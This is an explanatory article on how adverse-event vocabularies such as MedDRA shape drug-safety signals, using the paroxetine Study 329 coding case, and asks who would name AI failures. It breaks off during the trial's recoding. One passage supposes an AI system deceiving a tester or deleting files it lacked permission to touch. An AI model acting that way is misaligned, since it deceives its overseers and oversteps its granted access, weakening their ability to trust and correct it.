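# Who names AI failures, and how incident vocabularies shape oversight

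## How a report of harm becomes a number, and who makes the choices

An incident vocabulary is a fixed list of terms that people use to classify reports of harm. Medicine has relied on such lists for decades, and governments and researchers are now drawing them up for artificial intelligence (AI). Drug safety, which specialists call pharmacovigilance, is a good place to see how one works because regulators have written down nearly every step and researchers have tested several. The field's basic unit is the adverse event, which is any harmful or unwanted event after a patient takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.

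The definition leaves the cause open because a single case rarely settles it. Regulators look for causes by pooling thousands of reports and counting, but first someone has to decide which reports describe the same thing. That person usually doesn't know the patient, and sometimes works for the company that makes the drug.

### From the patient's words to a coded case

A few years ago a patient in Norway reported having "water in the body", with swollen cheeks, eyes and hands. Those words are the verbatim term, the description given by whoever first reported the event.

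Many events never get that far. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) traces the route a report takes inside a drug trial. The patient may or may not mention a symptom, depending partly on whether the doctor asks an open question or reads from a checklist. The doctor may leave the symptom out, especially if he thinks the drug didn't cause it. If he does write it down, a coder employed by the trial's sponsor codes the note.

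Once a drug is on sale, patients and doctors report harm to the manufacturer or to a regulator, which in the European Union means national agencies and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force since March 2026, requires a reportable case to have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine, and an adverse event or some other observation such as an overdose. The company must keep the reporter's own words and include them in its report. It has 15 calendar days to report an event that is serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect and other medically important events. "Unexpected" means that the product's label does not describe the event. A swollen face that soon went down would normally fall outside the 15-day rule, and local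 rules would determine whether and when the company had to report it.

In the next step, coding, someone replaces the verbatim term with one from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed and usually hierarchical list. For medicines this is generally MedDRA, a dictionary that regulators and industry built together. The coder picks a very specific entry. Each entry belongs to a preferred term, and analysts usually count at that level. In grouping, preferred terms are then combined into wider categories, up to whole organ systems.

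In *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®* (2025), Garmann, Samdal and colleagues gave the "water in the body" report and ten others to 26 of the 33 people who code such reports for Norway's public health bodies. The reference answer had three terms, "periorbital swelling" (around the eyes), "swelling face" and "peripheral swelling" (of the limbs). Nine coders gave all three. Others wrote "oedema" or "generalised oedema", and one chose "angioedema", a diagnosis of deep swelling that can close the airway. Across all the reports, 36% of answers matched the reference exactly.

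That figure probably makes everyday coding look worse than it is. The researchers deliberately picked ambiguous reports, and their reference answers were open to dispute. One report mentioned "low metabolism", a common Norwegian expression for an underactive thyroid. Twenty coders chose "hypothyroidism", and nobody chose the reference answer, "hypometabolism". About two-thirds of the substituted terms were also in the same group as the reference answer one level up, where a wider search would find them.

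Coders seem to disagree less on more ordinary material. Schroll and colleagues could find only one study of agreement between coders, in which two coders worked through 260 trial events and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. Garmann and colleagues note that in 2018 experts at the US Food and Drug Administration compared more than 3,000 codes chosen by patient groups with the regulators' own, and fewer than 3% differed.

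Random disagreement of this kind mostly makes a real link between drug and harm look weaker. It is a bigger problem when a coder's view of the drug affects the coding. One of the Norwegian reports described a brain haemorrhage in a patient admitted after a fall or faint, and it was unclear whether the patient had hit their head. In discussion, some coders said they would have added "head injury" if the drug acted on the brain, but not if it was a blood thinner. This is sensible clinical reasoning, but it lets a belief about the drug shape the data that analysts will use to test that belief.

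### Why replace the words at all

Despite these losses, the patient's words have to be coded, because nobody can count them as written. Schroll and colleagues point out that a comparison of raw text treats "headache" and "head pain" as different events. Real reports also contain misspellings and slang, and they come in dozens of languages. Software can now suggest codes, but someone still has to choose the categories it sorts the text into.

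Drug companies used to pick from several dictionaries of medical terms and often customised one for a particular trial. Each company could then count its own events, but its totals were hard to compare with those of other companies. Schroll and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which researchers coded the same trial data with two dictionaries, and the list of the ten most common events changed substantially. In another comparison, 16% of 204 reports on marketed drugs received terms that differed in medical meaning depending on the dictionary. Sometimes the product's label contained only one of the two terms, so the choice of dictionary could affect whether an event looked new.

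O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, say the shared dictionary lets analysts combine data from different sources. They work for the organisation that maintains it and are hardly neutral, but the two-dictionary experiments support this claim.

### Counting

Once the reports are coded, analysts can search them for a signal, which is a pattern worth investigating because it suggests that a product may cause a harm. A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) developed it on the United Kingdom's database of suspected drug reactions. The PRR is calculated from four counts.

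| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The top half is the share of drug X's reports that concern the event, and the bottom half is the same share for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports for drug X as for the other drugs. The rule that Evans and colleagues used, which is still familiar, requires a PRR of at least 2, at least 3 cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the drug and event had no connection. Without a connection, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance a little less than one time in twenty.

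Passing the rule does not show that a drug caused a reaction. When Evans and colleagues applied it to 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed a closer look. The PRR is also calculated only from reports, so it does not account for how many people took the drug.

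An invented example shows how much the result depends on coding. Drug X has 1,000 reports, 20 of which describe suicidal events. All other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 800 of which describe suicidal events. The shares are 2% and 0.8%, so the PRR is 2.5, and drug X meets every criterion. Filing the same patients' reports differently could change that result.

| How coders file the suicidal events | Drug X cases per term | PRR | Chi-squared | Signal? |
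|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under one term | 20 | 2.5 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Half of drug X's cases under another term | 10 | 1.25 | 0.5 | No |
| Half of every drug's cases under another term | 10 | 2.5 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Every drug's cases spread evenly over ten terms | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | No |

If coders file ten of drug X's cases under a milder-sounding heading, its share drops to 1% and the signal disappears. The ten cases would still be in the database, and might even raise a signal for the milder-sounding harm. If coders misfiled half of every drug's cases in the same way, the ratio would hold and the original signal would remain. Misfiling hides the signal when it affects one drug more than the others, which is why it matters whether a manufacturer's own staff do the coding. A trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, for instance, recorded suicidal events as "emotional lability".

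The cases can be spread over ten narrow terms without any bias. The PRR stays at 2.5 for each term, but drug X now has only two cases per term, which is below the minimum count. Loosening that minimum would not help, because chi-squared has fallen too. Even with five terms and four cases in each, chi-squared would reach only about 3.5.

Schroll and colleagues call this signal dilution and consider it a drawback of a more detailed dictionary. Careful coding rules can add to it. The manual they reviewed told coders to record an intentional overdose as an overdose, and a cut wrist as a "self inflicted laceration", unless the report clearly stated a suicidal purpose. This rule keeps coders from guessing at motives, but it also spreads suicide attempts across different terms.

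Using fewer, broader terms may not solve the problem, since a category such as "gastrointestinal events" groups nausea with bleeding ulcers. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends screening at the level of preferred terms. It reports that no larger official grouping has proved better for routine detection, but it allows analysts to combine terms that a doctor could not tell apart in a single patient.

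The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement. Setting them too low gives reviewers too many false alarms, while setting them too high delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. According to EMA, the choice of cut-offs affects performance much more than the choice among the ratios statisticians have proposed. To reduce false alarms, EMA prefers raising the minimum number of cases to raising the minimum ratio, which departs somewhat from the 2001 rule.

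### From signal to action

Once a signal exists, the next steps depend on human judgment rather than arithmetic. Whoever found the signal checks whether the evidence justifies going further, a step called validation. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) tells reviewers at this stage to look for further cases under related terms, which can bring together some of the scattered reports. But reviewers do this search only after they have a signal. If reports of a harm are split among too many terms to pass the screen, the search may never begin unless someone reading individual reports notices the harm.

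In the EU, a designated expert or member state then decides whether a validated signal merits discussion at European level. If it does, EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee takes it up. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the committee may recommend closing the matter, asking the manufacturer for more data or a new safety study, changing the product information, sending a warning to doctors, or beginning a formal review of the drug. When the committee asks for data, the company usually has two months to answer and the committee has 60 days to assess the reply. By then the committee is discussing a drug and a named event, several steps removed from the patient's own words.

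### Five decisions

Along this route people make five decisions about words and records, each carrying its own kind of power.

1. Who coins the term. A name suggests what sort of thing went wrong, and whether to look for the cause in the product, in the illness or in the person using it.
2. Who admits the term to the vocabulary. Analysts cannot count a harm under a name that the list lacks. The MedDRA release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and its maintainers had to issue 68 in a special update that April, as O’Hare and colleagues recount.
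3. Who assigns the term to a report. This person decides which total a case will add to, and can move a PRR from 2.5 to 1.25 without altering a single fact about a patient.
4. Who sets the reporting threshold, the definition that decides which events must be reported. Below it, an event may stay inside the company that learned of it.
5. Who holds and publishes the reports. Someone with the verbatim terms can recode the cases and check the result. Someone with only the finished table has to trust it.

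European drug regulation divides these powers. A manufacturer codes the events in its own trials, which gives it a good deal of power. But it can only propose terms for MedDRA, not add them, and it does not write the definition of a serious event. For drugs on sale, it must also pass the reporter's words on to regulators, who run their own database. The arrangement has gaps, as the paroxetine trial showed. Still, a company that wanted to hide a harm by renaming it would have to get past several other parties.

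### The same question for AI

The case for shared terms applies fairly directly to AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, argues in *Name it to tame it* that people need common terms to document AI failures and learn from them, and that regulators in different countries need the same points of reference. It has proposed a definition of an AI incident for that purpose.

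It is less clear who would make the five decisions for an AI failure. When a medicine causes harm, the patient or a doctor is usually the first to notice, and a second doctor can examine the patient for evidence. An AI system often runs on its developer's own computers. If it deceives a tester or deletes files it had no permission to touch, the developer's staff may be the first to see and describe the failure, and they hold the logs that anyone else would need to check their description. They may also have coined the word they use for it. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from public sources. If only the developer saw a failure, a monitor like this can use only the words the developer chose to publish.

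## MedDRA, the drug-safety dictionary built by regulators and industry

In the 1990s drug regulators and drug companies agreed to describe harm in one shared vocabulary, which became the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). They then had to decide who would own it, who would pay for it and who could add terms. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and industry associations, now owns it. Manufacturers helped build the dictionary and still help run it, although it is used to classify reports about their own products.

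### The dictionaries it replaced

Before MedDRA, the terms in a report depended largely on the country. Most European organisations used WHO-ART, the World Health Organization's (WHO) list of adverse reactions. American ones used COSTART, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Japan had J-ART. Organisations used these lists alongside a general catalogue of illnesses, usually some version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). According to ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), the old lists had too few specific terms and too few levels for searching, and they dealt badly with syndromes. Companies with enough money wrote their own dictionaries, including ADECS, which supplied the "emotional lability" heading in the paroxetine trial.

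A drug's maker might code its trials with ICD and its reports after launch with WHO-ART or COSTART, which made it hard to check whether a harm seen in the trials had turned up again in ordinary patients. Multinational companies also had to convert data between dictionaries to satisfy different regulators, and each conversion could delay or distort the data. So the companies had a commercial reason, apart from safety, to want a common dictionary.

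MedDRA began as a terminology belonging to the United Kingdom's Medicines Control Agency. A working party enlarged it into a first version, then spelled MEDDRA. In October 1994 ICH, then an informal conference, took up the idea of an international terminology and based it on the British one. Susan Wood of the UK agency chaired the expert group, whose members represented ICH's six sponsors: the European Commission, the FDA, Japan's health ministry, and the manufacturers' associations of Europe, the United States and Japan. WHO had an observer.

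ICH approved version 2.0 in July 1997. The FDA adopted it early, replacing COSTART that November when it opened a new reporting database. The first general release, version 2.1, came out in March 1999. It included terms from the older dictionaries and initially kept their codes so users could trace a term back. But its builders arranged the terms in a new hierarchy, and an old term was not always placed under the preferred term its users expected.

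WHO-ART lasted longer. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs WHO's global database of reports, had maintained it for three decades. According to UMC's *WHO-ART legacy service*, WHO-ART was the only terminology available for coding reactions in that database until 2008, and UMC has treated it as obsolete since 2015. *ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines* (Mezher, 2017) describes UMC helping countries move to MedDRA.

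### Who owned it, and who owns it now

At the conference where ICH approved version 2.0, a senior WHO official, Juhana Idanpaan-Heikkila, said that ICH should include all 191 WHO member states. ICH then had 17 members, according to The Pharma Letter's *ICH should include all WHO member states*. WHO had taken part in the dictionary project as an observer. His argument was about ICH as a whole, but it also applied to the dictionary, because more than 170 countries had no seat in the body choosing words their regulators might one day use.

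For years, a trade federation of drug makers legally owned the standard vocabulary for drug harms. Zhao-Wong (2008), in *MedDRA, SMQs, and Signal Detection*, explains that the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) held MedDRA "as a trustee of ICH". IFPMA also held the contract with the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which looks after the dictionary day to day. In 2008 the MSSO, which ICH had chosen by open tender, was part of Northrop Grumman, an American defence company.

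This was probably less of a problem than it sounds, because IFPMA did not decide on terms and a management board appointed by ICH's Steering Committee oversaw the MSSO. But industry was also strong on that committee. Three of ICH's six founding members were manufacturers' associations, and *Health Canada, SwissMedic Join ICH as Steering Committee Members* (Gaffney, 2014) notes that any one committee member could stop a proposed regulation.

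The trusteeship ended after ICH became an association with its own legal identity under Swiss law, which IFPMA (2015) announced in October 2015. ICH now holds the US trademark. A copy of the trademark record on TrademarkDir shows an ownership update in August 2018. IFPMA remains in ICH as a standing observer without a vote, according to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*.

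Industry still has a say in the dictionary through its regional associations. EFPIA, the European association, may appoint up to two representatives to the MedDRA Management Committee, which now oversees the MSSO. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) lists the committee's members as the ICH parties, the UK regulator and Health Canada, with WHO as observer. If "the ICH parties" means the six founders, five of the eight full members are public authorities and three are industry associations. The list includes no patients' organisation.

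Companies pay for MedDRA on a sliding scale based on annual turnover, and regulators get it free. In *MedDRA 5.0 released* (2002), Jack Fincham, a pharmacy dean at the University of Kansas, objected to the dictionary being proprietary and warned that health care organisations on tight budgets might not be able to afford it. That objection is much weaker now. By 2008 medical libraries, educational institutes and direct providers of care could subscribe free, and O’Hare and colleagues describe the same policy for academics and healthcare providers today. Fees for companies have also fallen. Mezher reports reductions for 2017 and 2018, which ICH attributed to the growing number of subscribers.

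### How a term gets in

Any MedDRA user can ask to add a term, change one or move one within the hierarchy. Users submit requests through an online tool to the MSSO's medical officers, who review them with an international panel. They check that each request is complete, medically accurate and consistent with the dictionary's conventions and accepted international standards. The English version comes out on 1 March and 1 September each year. Between releases, the MSSO publishes approved changes weekly so users can see what is coming.

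For the September 2022 release, the MSSO processed 1,083 requests. It approved 871, rejected 210 and postponed two, according to ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022). The newsletter RegIntelHub reports 1,380 requests and 1,042 approvals for the March 2026 release. The MSSO thus rejects or postpones roughly a fifth to a quarter of requests, which shows that review is more than a formality.

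The 2022 release notes attribute change requests to users and to the MSSO's own maintenance work, without separating companies from regulators or anyone else. The totals therefore don't show whether manufacturers dominate the process, or whether the MSSO approves their requests more often. Each English release does come with a report explaining the changes the MSSO considered, including those it rejected, and users can look up requests going back to version 5.1.

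The special COVID-19 update of 2020 showed how quickly the process can move. With the Management Committee's approval, the MSSO released the 68 terms on 19 April, seven weeks after a scheduled release that lacked them, rather than waiting for the next one in September. It also ran two online seminars in April for more than 1,100 people. Many of the early terms concerned tests, exposure and treatment, while later releases dealt more with vaccines and lasting illness. By March 2023, according to O'Hare and colleagues, the dictionary had gained more than 240 terms related to COVID-19.

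This case was easy in one respect, because regulators, companies and doctors all wanted the terms and nobody disputed that the disease existed. It is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the MSSO would add a term for a reaction that the drug's manufacturer denied.

### One term through five levels

MedDRA arranges its terms in five levels. The counts below are from the September 2022 release.

| Level | Number | Use |
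|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | 85,668 | The wording that a coder selects |
| Preferred term | 25,592 | A single medical concept, and the usual unit for counting |
| High level term | 1,737 | A group of related preferred terms |
| High level group term | 337 | A group of related high level terms |
| System organ class | 27 | The broadest grouping, such as heart disorders |

That release added the lowest level term "COVID-19 rebound", for illness that returns after a patient seems to have recovered. If a doctor reports this in someone who took an antiviral drug, the coder selects that term, and the higher levels follow automatically. The preferred term is "COVID-19" and the high level term is "Coronavirus infections". A high level group term joins that heading to related ones, and the top level is the system organ class "Infections and infestations".

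Adding a term to MedDRA does not guarantee that anyone will count it separately. The word "rebound" appears only at the lowest level in this path, so an analyst who counts preferred terms sees a rebound report as one more case of COVID-19. To find out whether the antiviral makes the illness come back, the analyst would have to think of searching one level down.

A preferred term can belong to more than one system organ class. Allergic skin reactions, for example, concern both the skin and the immune system. To stop summary tables from counting such a case twice, the maintainers give each preferred term one primary class, which for most diseases is the part of the body where the disease mainly shows itself. The designers grouped infections, tumours and congenital conditions by type instead, so that each type would appear together in routine tables and a signal would be easier to notice.

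The choice of primary class is partly subjective. Schroll and colleagues describe an HIV trial whose researchers decided in advance which class best suited each event for their purposes, and changed 23% of MedDRA's primary classes as a result.

MedDRA's hierarchy does not link some related events. "Hepatic function abnormal" falls under disorders of the liver and bile ducts, while "liver function test abnormal" falls under "Investigations", a class whose terms have no links to any other class. Most of the diagnostic terms for COVID-19 also went into "Investigations". A table arranged by organ class could put a patient with diagnosed COVID-19 in one row and a patient with only a positive test in another.

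Standardised MedDRA Queries are meant to deal with this. Each query is a ready-made list of preferred terms, from anywhere in the hierarchy, that relate to one medical question. The COVID-19 query, released by the MSSO in September 2020, can find infections, tests and exposures in a single search. It has a narrow form that favours cases very likely to be relevant and a broad form that also catches doubtful ones. By September 2022 MedDRA had 110 top-level queries.

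The queries seem to work much better for some adverse effects than for others. *MedDRA and pharmacovigilance*, a 2016 critical review in the French drug bulletin Prescrire, cites a test of four adverse effects in France's national database. Results varied widely, and in some searches fewer than half of the cases returned were relevant.

### Finer terms and uneven coding

MedDRA's larger vocabulary brings codes closer to what doctors write. In the 1997 experiment that Schroll and colleagues describe, MedDRA had an exact or acceptable match for 90% of the events, compared with 62% for COSTART.

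That precision spreads cases more thinly across terms, which causes signal dilution. The same trial data was coded with 169 different terms in COSTART and 267 in MedDRA. A 2002 study sampled about a sixth of WHO-ART's preferred terms and matched 315 WHO-ART terms to 943 in MedDRA, or about three for each old term. Very general complaints are split even further. "Pain", as it appeared on product labels, corresponded to 168 MedDRA terms, and "infection" to several hundred. In 2012 MedDRA had a little over 18,000 preferred terms. LIMSWiki, an online reference on laboratory software, now lists 27,163.

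Little evidence exists on how consistently people choose among MedDRA terms. The one agreement study that Schroll and colleagues found was a pilot in which two experienced coders, who had never used MedDRA before, disagreed 12% of the time. Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring terms, and the rate fell to about 5% higher up the hierarchy. A medical committee checked the codes against the original descriptions and judged 8% of them inaccurate even among events that the coders had thought easy. When the pilot's researchers extended the work to 1,640 events, the error rate was around 10%, but they did not report how often the coders disagreed.

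Neither that pilot nor the Norwegian exercise, which used deliberately ambiguous reports, gives a good estimate of how often experienced company coders make mistakes in routine work. Schroll and colleagues called for a thorough study in 2012 and suspected that companies might have run their own tests without publishing them.

The dictionary also changes between versions. When researchers updated a list of 436 lowest level terms from version 5.0 to version 6.1, 38 (9%) were assigned a different preferred term, organ class or both. Two tables made from the same reports a year or two apart can differ for this reason alone.

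Other rules affect the count before anyone looks at the codes. Trials usually report only "treatment emergent" events, meaning those that began or got worse after treatment started. A 2001 study found at least 26 ways of applying this definition. On one set of test data, the different methods gave between two and seven events.

For example, suppose a patient has a severe headache and then a mild one before the first dose, and another severe one afterwards. Analysts will count the last headache if they compare it with the most recent earlier one, but not if they compare it with the worst earlier one, because it is no more severe. The result also depends on whether they compare the raw words or the preferred terms.

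Each of these methods is defensible, but analysts often know which patients received the drug when they choose a method, so they could pick the one that makes the drug look best. A shared dictionary does not prevent this. Stating the method before anyone sees the results would help more.

### Overdoses and cut wrists

The October 2011 edition of ICH's guide to choosing terms told coders not to infer a suicide attempt from an intentional overdose or a cut wrist. Schroll and colleagues call this "unfortunate" because it makes suicide attempts much harder to detect in drug trials. An ICH working group revises the guide with every release of MedDRA, so coders today use a later edition.

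The rule is reasonable because coders have not met the patient, and people also take overdoses or cut themselves without meaning to die. If everyone applies it the same way, it should also reduce the number of cases in the drug and placebo groups to a similar degree. The comparison would then stay roughly fair, although the smaller numbers would make a real difference harder to detect.

But under the rule, the code depends heavily on how the investigator happened to describe the event. "Cut her own wrist" and "cut her own wrist in a suicide attempt" get different codes, and which one the investigator writes may depend on whether anyone asked the patient about her motive. If investigators in one trial never ask and those in another always do, the first trial will record fewer suicide attempts even if the patients behave identically.

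Analysts can recover some of the scattered cases afterwards. Zhao-Wong's list of queries in use by September 2007 already included one for depression and suicide or self-injury, but it helps only if someone runs it. In a 2006 survey of MedDRA users, most of the 12 who answered relied on the primary paths through the hierarchy, and few made much use of the secondary ones. The sample is tiny, and habits may well have changed since. It would be better to ask the investigator about motive at the time of the report, because a later search can't recover a motive that was never recorded.

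### Was joint ownership a good idea?

The strongest point in MedDRA's favour is that regulators and companies adopted it. By 2012 the European Union and Japan required companies to use it when they applied for approval, and it was the FDA's preferred terminology. Regulators outside the founding regions also adopted it. Australia's, for example, assigns MedDRA terms to a report before adding the report to its adverse events database, according to TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*. The number of subscribing organisations rose from 2,122 in early 2008 to more than 5,000 in 2017. Regulators could perhaps have imposed their own dictionary, but companies would have had less reason to make it work, and taxpayers would presumably have had to pay for it.

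Industry also brought knowledge and data. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-profit founded by WHO and UNESCO, convened senior scientists from regulators and drug companies to develop the standardised queries. They typically tested each draft query on at least one company's database and one regulator's, which had a good chance of catching a query that worked only on the kind of reports one side collected.

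Critics worry that MedDRA is so complicated that outsiders struggle to check it. Prescrire argues that because MedDRA is complex and there is little evidence on how well it performs, it is open to manipulation, error and bias, especially in clinical trial statistics. Some of this criticism now comes from people close to the dictionary. CIOMS's *MedDRA Labeling Groupings Webinar* acknowledges that MedDRA's fine detail can obscure safety communication.

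These objections seem stronger against the dictionary's size than against its ownership. Because requests and refusals are published, a long campaign to keep a harm out of the vocabulary would be fairly visible. The paroxetine trial went wrong at a different step, the choice of a heading for each event. MedDRA replaced the private dictionary, but coders can still choose between a blunt term and a milder one next to it, and they now have thousands more terms to choose from. Someone who wanted to play down a harm would probably gain more from that choice than from a seat on the Management Committee.

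Joint ownership by regulators and industry left out the people who take the medicines. The two groups designed MedDRA for their own work, and its language reflects that.

### A glossary written with patients

Researchers in Oxford have tried building a vocabulary with patients instead. Hong, Ostinelli and colleagues (2024), in *An online evidence-based dictionary of common adverse events of antidepressants*, started with 736 adverse-event terms from reports of 522 antidepressant trials. They matched these to MedDRA entries, which they merged into 97 concepts. They then took the list to a panel of eight people who had used antidepressants for depression, recruited by the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity. The panel held four two-hour workshops, and a separate focus group also gave its views.

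The glossary grew to 187 entries after feedback from patients. The researchers had at first put "feeling of panic" under "anxiety", for example, but separated them again after a member of the focus group said that feeling nervous and feeling panic were "very different feelings". The glossary also combines some terms that the trials had kept separate, such as "asthenia", "lassitude" and "lethargy", which all fall under "tiredness/weakness".

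The panel also cared about stigma, which is not among the criteria for a MedDRA request. It disliked the words "disorder" and "abnormal" unless the medical context called for them, so "ejaculation disorder" became "ejaculation problems". Other changes made terms easier to understand, such as replacing "dyskinesia" with "involuntary writhing movements". Panel members pointed out that plain language means different things to different readers, and they wanted explanations at more than one level.

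The glossary is meant to help patients and doctors discuss which side effects a patient most wants to avoid. Panel and focus group members thought it could do that, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether it changes anyone's treatment. It also does not replace MedDRA for counting side effects. The panel worked from terms that the trials' investigators, and often their coders, had already chosen, so it could not recover a symptom that a doctor never wrote down. If a trial had filed a suicide attempt under "emotional lability", the panel would have had only that term to translate.

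Cancer trials use a standard list of adverse events. Researchers worked with patients to produce a version of it, PRO-CTCAE, in which patients report their own symptoms. Hong and colleagues cite research that found it valid and reliable across a diverse group of trial patients. It supplements the clinicians' list, so a trial can record both the doctor's and the patient's account of a symptom.

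## Study 329, where suicidal acts were coded as "emotional lability"

In Study 329, a trial of paroxetine, a drug company coded suicidal acts as "emotional lability". Outsiders can now examine nearly every step of the trial. The company has posted its internal report online, critics have recoded the events from the investigators' own words, and the investigators have published a reply. The two sides still disagree about how much the coding mattered.

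### The trial

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored the trial to test whether paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil, helped adolescents with major depression. Between April 1994 and March 1997, psychiatrists at ten American and two Canadian centres enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo for eight weeks of treatment. Neither the patients nor their doctors were meant to know who was taking which treatment. The trial excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan, had attempted suicide during the current episode, or had ever attempted it by overdose.

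GSK's internal report, *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents*, was finished in November 1998. Keller, Ryan and colleagues published the journal article, *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, in July 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". Two of the 22 authors worked for the company. Brown University, where first author Martin Keller worked, called the drug "safe and effective" in a press release, *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001).

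The trial's protocol named two main measures of depression, and paroxetine did not beat placebo on either by more than chance could explain. The favourable conclusion rested on other measures. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial for the medical journal BMJ in *Restoring Study 329* and could not find those measures in any version of the protocol. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) reply in *Re: Restoring Study 329* that the academic authors added them before anyone knew which patients had taken which treatment, because the main rating scale suited young patients poorly. The argument over harm is separate, and much of it concerns vocabulary.

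### From the clinic to the published table

At the weekly visits, the doctor asked an open question, such as whether the patient had felt different in any way since the last assessment. If the patient described a problem, the doctor wrote it on the case report form, rated its severity and judged whether the study drug had caused it. The company then transferred the events to a listing for each patient and assigned a preferred term to each verbatim term.

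The protocol required adverse events to be coded but named no dictionary. SmithKline Beecham used ADECS, its private adaptation of COSTART. ADECS was no longer available when Le Noury and colleagues looked for it.

In one of their examples, the investigator wrote "sore throat" and the company's coders put "pharyngitis", meaning inflammation of the throat. Inflammation is the usual cause of a teenager's sore throat, but in someone taking an antidepressant of paroxetine's type, the cause can also be dystonia, an involuntary tightening of the muscles. Coding the event as "pharyngitis" excluded dystonia, which "sore throat" had left open, and moved the event to the respiratory diseases, where nobody looking for effects on the nervous system would find it.

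Under the same dictionary, suicidal thoughts and acts were mostly coded as "emotional lability", and aggression was coded as "hostility". In ordinary medical use, emotional lability means rapid mood swings. A doctor who saw the phrase in a table would probably picture a tearful or irritable teenager.

GSK's *Appendix VII*, a set of case narratives from paroxetine trials in adults, contains the same coding for events in 1993, before Study 329 had enrolled anyone, so probably no one picked the phrase to protect this trial. In a trial on obsessive-compulsive disorder, the investigator wrote "suicide attempt" for a 51-year-old woman on paroxetine, and the preferred term was "emotional lability". A 53-year-old woman in the same trial took an overdose while on placebo, and her "suicide attempt by drugs" got the same term. So did the "suicidal thoughts" of a 20-year-old in a trial on panic disorder.

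The label therefore looks like the company's usual practice for drug and placebo patients alike, and in Study 329 it did not much distort the comparison between groups. The published table lists emotional lability in six patients on paroxetine, three on imipramine and one on placebo, and hostility in seven, three and none. Readers could see from the table that both were more common on paroxetine, but not that the emotional lability cases concerned suicide.

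Keller and colleagues partly disclosed this. In their description of serious adverse effects, they explain emotional lability with the words "e.g., suicidal ideation/gestures" and report it in five paroxetine patients. A careful reader could have connected this passage to the table. The abstract, which is all that many doctors read, does not mention suicidal events.

### Grouping, thresholds and blame

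Keller and colleagues also made the difference harder to notice by listing emotional lability and hostility under "nervous system", together with headache and dizziness, which were common in every group. The paroxetine patients had 115 events under that heading and the placebo patients had 65, a rate per patient about 1.7 times as high on paroxetine. Without the headaches and dizziness, the totals fall to 61 and 15, and the ratio rises to 3.8. The remaining events still include sleepiness, insomnia and tremor, so they are far from a pure count of psychiatric harm.

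The table also left out any event that affected fewer than 5% of the patients in every group. Le Noury and colleagues point out that coders might file agitation under five different terms, including nervousness and anxiety. A problem that affected one patient in ten could then be left out of the table. Schroll and colleagues described the same kind of signal dilution, but without a cut-off.

In this trial, however, the vague label may have kept suicidal events in the table. The table included an event only if it reached 5%, which took five patients in the paroxetine group. Emotional lability was recorded in six. If the coders had used separate terms for suicidal thoughts, gestures and attempts, each might have fallen short, and the table might have shown no suicidal events. More explicit terms would have helped only if the table had no such threshold or if someone had added their counts together.

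The investigators' judgements about cause also made the serious events look less important. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse effects, compared with two on placebo. Ten of the eleven had psychiatric effects, but the treating investigators attributed only one of the eleven events, a headache, to paroxetine. Le Noury and colleagues found that some investigators had learned which treatment a patient was on before judging the cause. One, knowing that a suicidal patient was taking placebo, recorded the event as "definitely related" to the study medication, on the grounds that the placebo hadn't worked.

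SmithKline Beecham made most of the five decisions about words and records here. It owned the dictionary, so it decided which terms existed, and its staff assigned them. It also kept the case report forms, which nobody outside the company could recode. The academic authors say they had access to the data and approved the manuscript, so they shared responsibility for the 5% rule and the groupings in the published table.

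### Recoding the events

In 2013 an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) asked drug companies to correct trials they had misreported or never published. If a company declined, independent researchers would try to do so. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329. It told the researchers that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of the investigators and was not false or misleading, but it agreed to let them see the data.

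Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events in MedDRA. A research assistant first copied the verbatim terms and the company's codes into spreadsheets, leaving out the drug names. One researcher then coded each verbatim term, and another checked the coding. Most of the coding was easy because MedDRA usually had an entry close to what the investigator had written.

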